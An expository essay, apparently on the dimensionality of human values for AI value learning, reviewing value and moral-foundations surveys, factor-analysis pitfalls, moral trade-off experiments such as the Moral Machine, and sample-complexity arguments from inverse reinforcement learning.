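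The World Values Survey says on its website that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions of cross-cultural variation. This reasonably summarizes how national averages differ, but it would be a poor guide to what any particular Swede or Nigerian cares about. Even so, researchers have since used the axes to study people's preferences between chatbot answers.

### Six components in economic choices

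Surveys of values depend on what people say about themselves. *Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) instead relied mostly on choices that could affect participants' pay, which averaged about $9. It measured 21 kinds of economic behaviour in a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. The team measured many of the behaviours twice, which let them correct the correlations for careless or random answers, and then used PCA to reduce the 21 behaviours to six components.

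| Component | Share of variation | Main behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | 14% | altruism, trust, returning favours |
| Risk aversion when selling | 13% | price for giving up a lottery ticket, caution about gains and losses |
| Inequality aversion and risk aversion when buying | 11% | dislike of having more or less than others, price offered for a lottery ticket |
| Overconfidence | 8% | overrating one's score, one's rank and one's accuracy |
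| Impulsivity | 8% | paying to punish other players, impatience |
| Uncertainty | 7% | dislike of unknown odds and of lotteries within lotteries |

Together, the six components explain 60% of the variation in the 21 behaviours. If the behaviours were unrelated, six components would explain 29%. Some groupings are surprising. For example, people who paid to punish a player who returned none of the money a partner had sent also tended to pay to punish the generous partner.

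Chapman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between the price at which people would sell a lottery ticket and the price they would pay for one. Economists usually treat attitude to risk as one trait, so they would expect the two prices to rise and fall together, because a person who dislikes risk should both sell cheaply and offer little. The result resembles Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding that students' preferences depended on whether they were choosing bets or pricing them. But it shows more structure than random inconsistency would, because each price belongs to its own cluster of related behaviours. Chapman and colleagues know of no existing theory that predicts the whole pattern.

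### Rival counts for morality

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed Moral Foundations Theory, which proposes that moral judgement rests on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored questions, six for each concern. Half ask people how relevant a consideration, such as whether anyone suffered, is to deciding right and wrong, and half ask how much they agree with moral statements.

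It is doubtful that the answers have five dimensions. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* reviews studies that recovered the five factors, often with a mediocre fit, and others that grouped them into two, an "individualizing" factor (care and fairness) and a "binding" factor (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Several studies outside rich Western countries could not reproduce the five factors.

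Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the earlier models on 2,271 people and found that none fitted adequately. They built a new model and replicated it in further samples, for a total of 11,496 people. Care and fairness stayed the same, but loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, purity and sanctity became separate factors, and authority narrowed to hierarchy. Above these seven factors, the model has the two broader factors and a general factor that may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements. The model could therefore support a count of either two or seven moral dimensions.

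The format of the questions also affects how many dimensions a survey finds. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* compared Dutch versions of the two instruments in 1,496 students. The Sacredness Scale, which asks people how much money they would need to be paid to violate a moral rule, had the expected five factors. For a 20-question version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, five factors were too many, because answers on sanctity and fairness were very highly correlated. The shortening of the questionnaire may partly explain this.

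Comparing cultures requires survey questions to mean the same thing everywhere. If "purity" suggests sexual restraint in one country and clean food in another, the same factor name covers two different concerns. According to *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 27 countries and found that it did not converge well across them.

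The theory's developers revised it in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), where Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues replace fairness with two concerns, equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they deserve). They developed a new questionnaire with data from 25 populations and report that its six factors hold up well across cultures. The split makes sense because someone can care strongly about rewarding hard work but be indifferent to equal shares.

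Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues base their theory, Morality as Cooperation, on the problems of cooperation that game theory describes. It has seven kinds of moral concern: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. *Mapping Morality with a Compass* (2019) reports four studies that supported these seven factors but not the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory. The paper also criticises Moral Foundations Theory for having no separate place for family or property.

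Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray think all these lists miss what moral judgements have in common. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), they argue that people judge an act wrong to the extent that they see someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. The harm only has to be perceived. A man who condemns flag-burning may believe that it injures the nation or insults dead soldiers, even if someone else sees no harm in it. In experiments that Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward published in 2014, people perceived victims even in seemingly victimless offences.

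The claim that perceived harm drives moral judgement is compatible with surveys finding several factors, because those factors describe how people differ. If people varied independently in how readily they saw harm to animals, to the nation and to God, a survey would find three factors even if perceived harm determined every judgement.

Schein and Gray face the harder question of whether people perceive harm before or after they judge an act wrong. If someone already thinks flag-burning is wrong and then looks for a victim, the judgement leads them to perceive harm. To predict that person's judgements, a machine would also have to learn where they see harm, which could take as long as learning their moral views directly.

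### Why the counts differ

Part of the explanation is that researchers tend to find the dimensions they wrote questions for.

| Survey | Questions or tasks | Dimensions intended | Dimensions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined Schwartz values | 57 | 19 | 19, of which two were hard to tell apart |
| Inglehart–Welzel axes | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 30 | 5 | 2, 5 or 7 |
| Its 2023 revision | 36 | 6 | 6 |
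| Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire | 42 | 7 | 7 |
| Econographics | 21 | none specified | 6 |

Surveys don't always find the number of dimensions their designers intended, as the original moral foundations show, but they can't reveal a dimension they hardly ask about. If only one question concerns property, differences in the answers will seem specific to that question. If we add four more, about theft, squatting, lost wallets and borrowed tools, the answers may correlate and produce a "property" factor, although nobody's values have changed. Chapman and colleagues had only one measure of patience, so it could not form a cluster. It was weakly related to several components, which together left 65% of its variation unexplained.

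Inglehart and Welzel chose their ten questions to represent two dimensions that Inglehart had found earlier with 22 variables. They needed questions that had appeared in every round of the survey, and they report essentially the same results with 20 or 30 variables. So their choice probably didn't create the dimensions, but it makes 71% an unreliable estimate of how much of all cultural variation the dimensions capture. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* added six values from another scale to Schwartz's 19 and mapped all 25 together. The circular arrangement mostly held, though the map fit the data relatively poorly.

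#### Averaging by country

Inglehart and Welzel attribute the weaker pattern among individuals to random error, which cancels out when they average thousands of answers. Real disagreement between compatriots cancels out as well. Suppose that 20% of the variation in each of two questions lies between countries, where the answers correlate at 0.9, and 80% lies within countries, where they correlate at 0.1. Across all individuals the correlation is

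0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

With two questions, a single dimension explains (1 + correlation) / 2 of the variation, which is 95% for the country averages but 63% for individuals. This gap can arise even if everyone answers carefully, because averaging discards most of the ways in which people differ.

#### Centring each person's scores

Some people rate nearly everything as important. Researchers who study Schwartz's values usually remove this tendency by subtracting each person's average rating from all their ratings, which is called centring. Suppose three people rate security 6, 3 and 2, and adventure 4, 3 and 1. The raw ratings correlate at 0.89. After centring, the scores are 1, 0 and 0.5 for security and −1, 0 and −0.5 for adventure, which correlate at −1. With only two values, centring always produces this result if people's centred scores differ at all. With ten equally variable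 values, it forces the average correlation between them to about −0.11. Some of the opposition between values on the circle could therefore come from centring.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed value ratings from six samples, the largest of which had 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. In the raw ratings, the first principal component explained between 27% and 46% of the variation and was almost identical to each person's average rating, with correlations of at least 0.978. Centring, which subtracts that average from each person's ratings, therefore removes almost exactly one dimension, the largest.

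Borg and Bardi also mapped people and values together, placing each person nearest the values they rated highest. With raw ratings from a small British sample, a flat map made no sense, but a three-dimensional one contained the familiar circle in a nearly flat plane. People's distance from that plane mostly reflected their average rating. The other samples they mapped this way had the same structure, so centring doesn't create the order of the values around the circle, though it does make the circle look neater. In the large European sample, forcing the values onto a perfect circle gave an error score of 0.101 with raw ratings and 0.045 with centred ones. But when the values could lie anywhere on a flat map, centring slightly increased the error in all six samples.

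Whether to count the extra dimension depends on what it reflects. Schwartz thinks it mainly reflects how people habitually use the rating scale, and argues that behaviour depends on the relative importance of values. Borg and Bardi suspect that some people really are more guided by values than others. In the European data, people with higher average ratings reported a stronger sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22). Centring also cut the correlation between self-direction and having a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11. These results support Borg and Bardi's interpretation, but not conclusively, because people who readily agree with one kind of question may do the same with another.

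#### Deciding when to stop

PCA can extract as many components as there are variables, so the analyst needs a rule for how many to keep. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it explains relative to a single variable. The Kaiser criterion keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis generates random data with the same numbers of people and variables, and keeps only components that explain more than the corresponding components in the random data. Since random data always produce some eigenvalues above 1, parallel analysis is usually stricter.

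Chapman and colleagues used parallel analysis and kept six components, while the Kaiser criterion would have given eight. With a seventh component, overconfidence splits in two, and with an eighth, generosity splits into one component for returning favours and another for altruism and trust. With only five, the uncertainty component is absorbed into overconfidence and impulsivity. The other groupings barely change, which suggests the clusters are real and their exact number depends partly on how much detail the researcher wants.

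The six components leave out 40% of the variation, which matters as much for value learning as the number of components. Random answers probably don't account for most of that 40%, because the team corrected for measurement error. Much of how these people differ seems to be specific to particular behaviours, as Lauderdale and colleagues found for political opinions.

### Whether the factors exist inside anyone

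Even if every survey found the same six factors, it wouldn't follow that each person's mind contains six corresponding mechanisms. The psychologist Denny Borsboom, with Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, makes this argument in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). A factor explains differences between people in a population, but the processes that produce one person's answers may be organised quite differently.

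The pattern of differences between people can differ from the pattern of changes within each person. In an invented example, Rosa rates success 6 and pleasure 4 on working days, and reverses the ratings on holidays. Karl rates success 4 and pleasure 2 on working days, and also reverses them on holidays. Rosa averages 5 on both values and Karl averages 3 on both, so a single factor explains all the difference between their averages. But for each of them, one rating goes up exactly when the other goes down. A survey that questioned both people on the same day would find the factor and miss this trade-off.

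People usually answer these surveys only once, so the data can show how people differ from one another but not how each person varies over time. To conclude that a factor works inside individuals, we would have to survey the same people repeatedly or assume that they vary over time in the same way as they differ from one another.

One argument for the factors is that they are heritable. In a twin study of the moral foundations, Zakharin and Bates estimated that genes account for roughly half the variation in the individualizing factor and two-thirds of that in the binding factor, so the factors are unlikely to be merely products of the questionnaire's wording. Heritability is weaker evidence that each factor is a single mechanism, because a factor that mixes several heritable traits would be heritable too. If two unrelated traits vary equally and are each 50% heritable, their sum is also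 50% heritable, even if no gene or brain process affects both.

A more practical defence of value surveys is that they predict behaviour. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* cites studies that link Schwartz's values to many specific behaviours and find the same circular pattern among those behaviours. Moral questionnaires have predicted behaviour less well. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in two studies and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in a third, and found that scores on them predicted concrete moral behaviour poorly.

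When values do predict something, the best number of values to measure depends on what we want to know. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued societal security were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, while valuing personal security made no difference. A single security score would have hidden this. Borsboom's objection also applies even when prediction succeeds. Knowing that Rosa scores higher than Karl may help us predict which of them will work harder, but we still wouldn't know how either of them decides.

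The best reply comes from studies of individuals. The maps that place people and values together start from each person's own profile of ratings, and most profiles fit the circle. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in the UK and Brazil to compare what different values mean, and found arrangements broadly like Schwartz's within individuals as well as between them. But these studies describe each person's ratings or concepts at one time, and a profile that fits the circle doesn't show that a change in one value raises or lowers another.

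Experiments come closer to showing that. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Gregory Maio and colleagues led people to change how important they considered one group of values. Compatible values also became more important, opposing ones became less important, and those at right angles on Schwartz's circle stayed the same. In other experiments, reminding people of achievement made them solve more of a puzzle and help the experimenter less, while reminding them of benevolence did the reverse. Psychologists have struggled to replicate many experiments that rely on such reminders, so these results are tentative. The experiment on changing values used a different method and gives more direct evidence that the conflicts on the circle operate within people. It supports the arrangement of the values but not any particular number of them. It also doesn't measure how much of one value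 a person would give up for another, which experiments on moral dilemmas try to measure.

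## How people trade one value against another

We can know that someone cares about both honesty and kindness without knowing what they will do when the two conflict. They might trade one for the other at a fixed rate, refuse to give up any honesty, or follow different rules in different situations. A value learner therefore has to work out both what a person's values are and how the person combines them.

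### Four ways to combine two values

Suppose a doctor can answer a frightened patient in three ways. The blunt truth (A) scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, a comforting lie (B) scores 0 for honesty and 10 for kindness, and a tactful half-answer (C) scores 4 for both.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. If honesty has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, the totals are

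A = 10w
B = 10(1 − w)
C = 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

At least one of the two weights is 0.5 or more, so either A or B always scores at least 5. No weighted sum ranks C first, although many people would choose it.

Other rules treat C differently. Under strict priority, the doctor compares the answers on the more important value and uses the other only to break ties. A threshold rule rejects any answer that falls below a minimum on either value. With diminishing returns, each extra point counts for less than the one before. We can represent this by adding the square roots of the scores. Under a more extreme rule, the doctor considers only each answer's lower score and picks the answer whose lower score is highest.

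| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |
| Strict priority for honesty | 10 | 0 | 4 | A |
| Threshold of 3 on each value | fails | fails | passes | C |
| Diminishing returns | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4 | C |
| Highest lower score | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |

Scalarisation is the engineering term for combining several scores into one number, often with a weighted sum. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a weighted sum to represent each person's value system. The paper also describes systems that rank values in a strict order. A learner that allows only weighted sums would have to treat the doctor's choice of C as a mistake, or change the scores until C won.

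Choosing C is consistent with having a single utility function, such as the sum of the square roots of the scores. It also doesn't change the number of values, because every rule in the table uses the same two scores.

### Soldiers against civilians

Most experiments on moral dilemmas can't distinguish these rules because they don't offer a compromise. In the trolley problem, for example, people must either push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others or let the five die. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) uses a wartime dilemma with options in between. One country is certain to defeat another, but it can choose how. If it fights only the opposing army, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs cities and kills 4 million civilians, the war will end at once and almost no soldiers will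 die. It can also combine the two, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

The team put 21 versions of this dilemma to 1,745 American adults, who chose the outcome that felt morally right. The number of soldiers saved per civilian death ranged from 1.17 to 7. Everyone answered all 21 versions twice, once with conscripted soldiers and civilians who had opposed the war, and once with either volunteer soldiers or civilians who had supported the war.

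Most people (71%) chose a compromise in at least one round. These people chose one 58% of the time when they could, so occasional misclicks don't explain their choices.

Guzmán and colleagues checked whether the answers were consistent using a test from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Suppose that Maya, given the original numbers, sacrifices all 4 million civilians to save 6 million soldiers. She could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 3 million soldiers, so she must think that saving 6 million soldiers is better than sparing 2 million civilians and saving no soldiers. In another version, 2 million civilians and 7 million soldiers are at risk, and she spares all the civilians and saves no soldiers. She could have saved 7 million soldiers instead, so she must think that sparing 2 million civilians is better than saving 6 million soldiers. This contradicts her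 first choice, and no utility function that increases with every extra life saved could produce both.

Someone answering 21 versions could commit up to 152 such violations. The team compared people's answers with those of simulated respondents. The table gives the results for the round with conscripts and civilians who opposed the war.

| Respondents | No violations | Seven or fewer |
|---|---|---|
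| Everyone | 71% | 94% |
| People who compromised in this round | 59% | 92% |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% |
| Simulated: each answer drawn from what people chose in that version | about 0% | 5% |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one random slip | 39% | 76% |

People were much more consistent than the gambling experiments would lead us to expect, but they didn't necessarily trade soldiers for civilians at a fixed rate. Someone with a fixed rate would sacrifice every civilian when the number of soldiers saved per civilian was above that rate, and none when it was below. They would compromise only if the two were equal.

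Diminishing returns fit the average answers better. The function that the team fitted is very close to

rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c is the number of civilians spared, s the number of soldiers saved, and α the weight on civilians. In the round with conscripts and unwilling civilians, α was 0.61. When the outcome spares 1 million civilians and saves 4.5 million soldiers, this function makes one more civilian worth about 2.7 soldiers. When it spares 3 million civilians and saves 1.5 million soldiers, one more civilian is worth only about 0.9. The rule stays the same while the rate of exchange changes.

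The weights also depended on who had chosen to take part in the war. The last two columns show what the fitted function recommends for the original dilemma, in millions of lives.

| Version | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

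Between the two rounds, 78% of people changed at least some of their answers, and most people's changes never put more of the harm on the unwilling group. A learner trained only on the answers about conscripts would predict the answers about volunteers poorly, even though most people were consistent in both rounds. It would need to account for how much willingness matters.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has an unconscious system that builds a temporary utility function for each dilemma and finds the best available option. They argue that conscious reasoning couldn't keep the answers consistent, because a person might have to remember as many as 435 comparisons. But we can't tell from consistent answers how a person arrived at them, because simple rules can produce them too. Someone who always saved half of each group would make the choices that maximise c × s, so their answers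 would be consistent except for rounding. Not everyone can have followed that rule, since on average people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

The results are a problem for the psychologist Joshua Greene, who has argued that the thought of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm that people can't weigh against other considerations. If so, people would choose one extreme or the other. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that the theory still can't explain why the compromises were so consistent. Most people don't seem to have been following an absolute ban on killing civilians. But 21% of the participants gave the same kind of extreme answer every time in both rounds, and some of them may have been following one.

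### Trades that people refuse to consider

The war dilemma sets lives against lives, but people react very differently when someone proposes trading a life for money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods. It calls trading a sacred value for an ordinary one a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

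In their first experiment, members of student political groups judged things that people might buy and sell. Five were routine, such as food and house cleaning, and nine were taboo, including votes, body parts and adoption rights for orphans. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 for the routine exchanges and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Neither kind annoyed libertarians much, while socialists disliked even some of the routine exchanges. What counts as sacred therefore varies between communities.

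The second experiment asked 228 people to judge a hospital director called Robert. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, Johnny, or use the money for equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, there was one liver and two sick boys. Some participants read that Robert had decided quickly, and others that he had thought about it for a long time. Their average outrage was as follows:

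| Robert's decision | Long thought | Quick decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's other needs over Johnny | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Johnny over the hospital's other needs | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| One child over the other | 3.18 | 4.37 |

Participants thought better of Robert when he thought hard about which child to save, but worse of him when he thought hard about whether to save Johnny or the budget, even if he saved Johnny. Tetlock and colleagues summarise this attitude as "To compare is to destroy". Participants who had read about the choice between Johnny and the budget were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, as though they wanted to reaffirm their values.

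These experiments measure how people judge someone who considers a trade, not how they would trade themselves. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a community can declare a value infinitely important while its members' choices imply that it isn't. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, Robert could say that the $1 million would save other patients.

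A refusal to trade is hard for a value learner to interpret. People may refuse because they put one value strictly above the other, because the offer falls below some threshold, or because they don't want to be the kind of person who would consider such a trade. Refusing may also save effort. Hanselmann and Tanner propose in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make decisions easier by removing the need to weigh the options. In their two experiments, the difficulty of a decision and the distress it caused followed different patterns, which fits the idea that a taboo choice can be distressing without being difficult.

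### Values that no scale can rank

Some philosophers argue that certain values can't be compared at all. Drawing on Joseph Raz's 1986 work, Tetlock and colleagues use the term "constitutive incommensurability" for cases where comparing two things undermines one of them. On this view, someone who would put a price on a friendship doesn't fully understand what it is to be a friend, so refusing to name a price is part of valuing the friendship.

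Incomparability can also arise without any taboo. Suppose neither teaching nor music seems the better career to Leo. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for teaching should make him prefer teaching. If it doesn't, the careers apparently weren't equal. Raz takes this to be a mark of incomparability. Ruth Chang proposes instead that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that Leo can compare a hopeless career in music with a good one in teaching, and that if we improve the musical career in tiny steps, it's hard to believe that any single step makes the comparison impossible.

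Either view contradicts the completeness axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which allows only better, worse or equal. An ordinary record of choices can't reveal this, because Leo has to take one of the jobs and will be recorded as preferring it.

Repeated choices are more informative than single ones. Suppose Leo faces many similar choices between a teaching job and a music job, and picks teaching half the time. When he chooses between two teaching jobs that differ only in salary, he picks the better-paid one 99% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means the higher salary adds 4.6 points to the teaching job's score, so the model predicts that he will also pick the better-paid teaching job over music 99% of the time. If he does so only 55% of the time, no fixed scores can reproduce his choices.

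Even that result wouldn't prove that the careers are incomparable. People may simply make more errors when they compare very different things, or Leo may be unsure which career he would enjoy. An experimenter could let him answer "neither is better", or see whether he would pay to postpone the decision, but he might do either if he were merely unsure. Choice data can therefore show that a single score with uniform noise is wrong, but not whether the cause is incomparability, parity or doubt. A cautious learning system could leave the decision to Leo in all three cases, so it might not have to distinguish between them.

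### Forty million decisions about a car crash

Experiments with two values leave open how people handle many considerations at once. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories through an online game. In each round, a self-driving car is about to crash, and the player decides who dies. The game varied nine things:

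- whether the victims were humans or pets
- whether the car swerved or stayed on course
- whether it spared passengers or pedestrians
- how many it spared
- their sex
- their age
- their fitness
- their social status
- whether pedestrians were crossing legally

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over everything else, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves, all nine average preferences kept the same direction when players were divided by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion. The strength of the preferences varied between countries. The countries fell into three groups that broadly matched the cultural map of Inglehart and Welzel. The "Eastern" group, which includes Japan and Indonesia,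 had a weaker preference for sparing the young, and the "Southern" group, mostly in Latin America, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

The players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. The averages also don't show what rule any player followed. Suppose each player follows a strict priority, with 80% always saving the larger group and the other 20% always saving the younger one. A choice between saving two old men and saving one boy then splits 80–20, and a Bradley–Terry model gives the old men a score 1.39 points higher than the boy's, as if every player had weighed numbers against age.

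*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) examined how well simple rules could predict the pooled choices, using the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The simplest weighted model gave each type of character a value, added up the values on each side and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference. A second model added penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing illegally, for a total of 22 adjustable parameters. The paper compared these models with a neural network with over 3,000 parameters, which could combine the same information in any way that improved its predictions.

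| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Sum of the characters' values | 71.9% |
| Sum with the two penalties | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Sum with many extra rules | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is an optimistic ceiling, because it was calculated from the same answers it predicts. The network performed worse than the weighted models on small samples and overtook them only with a large amount of data.

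Agrawal and colleagues used the network to find what the weighted model missed. Looking for the model's biggest errors in the raw data can be misleading. In one dilemma, for example, 99.4% of 649 players apparently chose to kill four humans and save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11.3% to 25.5% chose to kill the humans. The 99.4% figure was probably noise, and the network, which was trained on all the dilemmas together, didn't reproduce it. The team therefore looked for cases where the weighted model's predictions differed from the network's, added a rule that explained the difference, and repeated the process.

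The first new rule was that humans come before animals, even when the humans are crossing illegally and saving them means swerving. The weighted model had got such cases wrong because the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Later rounds suggested three subtler effects, which the team tested in new experiments:

- People didn't fully extend the protection of humans to criminals. When the alternative was a dog, they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people.
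- They partly excused children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. In a weighted sum, adding the same adult to both sides changes nothing, because the adult's value cancels out.
- When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a man rather than a woman, or for a large person rather than an athlete, people treated the pedestrian almost as if they were crossing illegally. They gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt.

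The new experiments confirmed the first and third effects in every comparison, and the second in three of the four comparisons where the team expected it.

So a short list of weights predicts the pooled choices almost as well as the network does, but the remaining errors follow a pattern, because the value of saving someone depends on who else is there and what they were doing. *Resource-rational contractualism* gives a reason to expect this. It argues that moral rules save people the effort of negotiating an agreement in every case. A rule that suits most cases will need exceptions where people would plausibly have agreed on something else, such as holding an adult responsible for a child's crossing.

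A difference of 1.2 percentage points would hardly matter in a forecast of what most players do, but a car that followed the weighted model could get a whole class of cases wrong. Even a model that matched the players perfectly wouldn't settle how the car should behave. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017 that cars should make no distinction by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data.

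### When changing one value moves others

People's values can also shift together, as in the experiment where raising one value on Schwartz's circle lowered those opposite it. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) ask whether something similar happens when developers push a language model towards one value. They generated 29,568 combinations of a social situation, a value and an action that expresses or suppresses it. They had models rate the actions on a five-point scale before and after the push, then converted the ratings into scores from −1 to 1 for each of Schwartz's ten values.

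They tried to strengthen security and to weaken power, hedonism and stimulation. They did this in four models by putting two, four or eight examples in the prompt. They also trained one of the four, Qwen3-4B, to weaken power.

Each attempt has a gain, which is the change in the target value's score, and a coupling score, which measures how correlated the changes in different values were across situations. With prompts, gains ranged from −0.18, where the prompt backfired, to 0.83, while coupling scores ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15. But similar gains sometimes came with different coupling scores. A prompt with two examples favouring security gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a gain of 0.08 with coupling of 0.11, and GPT-4o-mini a gain of 0.07 with coupling of 0.15.

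Chen and Shen conclude that alignment produces structured trade-offs between values, but the numbers suggest that these were weak. Their formula squares all the correlations between the ten values, adds them up, divides by ten and takes the square root. If it included each value's correlation of 1 with itself, the result could never be below 1, so the reported scores must leave those out. That leaves 90 correlations, and if all of them have size r, the coupling score is

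√(90r² / 10) = 3r

A score of 0.12 therefore corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04, although particular pairs of values may be more closely linked.

The training results are also less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Chen and Shen write that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, achieved higher gains with little extra coupling. But across six checkpoints, the gains from supervised fine-tuning ranged from −0.081 to 0.029. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reached a gain of 0.125, with coupling between 0.122 and 0.158. In this test, the method that changed the target more also tended to have somewhat higher coupling.

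Conformity, tradition and security often had the highest coupling, which Chen and Shen see as a sign that the models reflect the human circle of values, where the three are neighbours. But coupling uses squared correlations, which have no sign, so a high score doesn't show whether two values rose together or one rose as the other fell. Chen and Shen also define a more direct measure of trade-offs, the average change in every other value per unit gained in the target, but their main comparisons rely on coupling.

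## Whether fewer dimensions make values easier to learn

A learner with fewer quantities to estimate often does better when data are scarce, as the simple models of the Moral Machine choices did. In *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, Zarncke estimates that learning values with ten dimensions takes 200 times fewer demonstrations than learning values with 1,000. He writes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples. The 200-fold and 20 billion figures both come from a theorem about machines that learn by watching an expert.

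### Where the 20 billion comes from

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use inverse reinforcement learning to help a machine do as well as an expert it watches, such as a driver. The machine knows that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, but it doesn't know the weights. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng prove that m demonstrations are enough if

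m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

- **m** is the number of independent demonstrations, each of which is a sequence of situations.
- **k** is the number of features.
- **γ** is the discount factor. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, so 0.9 means looking about 10 steps ahead and 0.99 about 100.
- **ε** is how far the machine's expected total reward may fall short of the expert's.
- **δ** is the probability that the guarantee fails.

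Zarncke sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With ten features and γ at 0.9, the first part of the formula is 20 / 0.01² = 200,000 and the second is ln 400, or about 5.99. Multiplying them gives about 1.2 million demonstrations.

| | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million | 177 |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |

The arithmetic is right, but Zarncke describes ε = 0.1 as a "10% tolerance of regret", and ε is an absolute amount of reward. The maximum total reward is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the first row and 100 in the second, so an ε of 0.1 is 1% of the maximum in the first row and 0.1% in the second. If we allow a shortfall of 10% of the maximum, ε(1 − γ) equals 0.1 for any γ, and the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for 1,000.

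### Enough is not the same as necessary

The theorem gives the number of demonstrations that would be sufficient, but a machine might need far fewer. Zarncke treats this number as a minimum by writing "at least 20 billion".

In one of Abbeel and Ng's own experiments, a simulated expert moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks. Each block was a separate feature, and about one in ten carried a reward. The machine came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while the formula gives about 100,000 for 64 features, even with the 10% tolerance.

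In another experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. With 15 features, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. The machine reproduced every style recognisably from one demonstration, but Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score it against.

One result supports Zarncke's general idea. When Abbeel and Ng specified which of the 64 blocks carried rewards, the machine needed fewer demonstrations. But nothing in their experiments suggests a 200-fold reduction.

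### Why the number of features hardly matters

The factor of k in the formula comes from the method of proof. The machine estimates how much of each feature the expert accumulates on average, then looks for behaviour that accumulates similar amounts. Abbeel and Ng require the straight-line distance between the true averages and the estimates to be small. If each of k estimates is off by 0.1, that distance is 0.1 × √k. To keep the distance within the same limit, each estimate must be √k times more accurate than it would need to be with one feature, which takes k times as many demonstrations.

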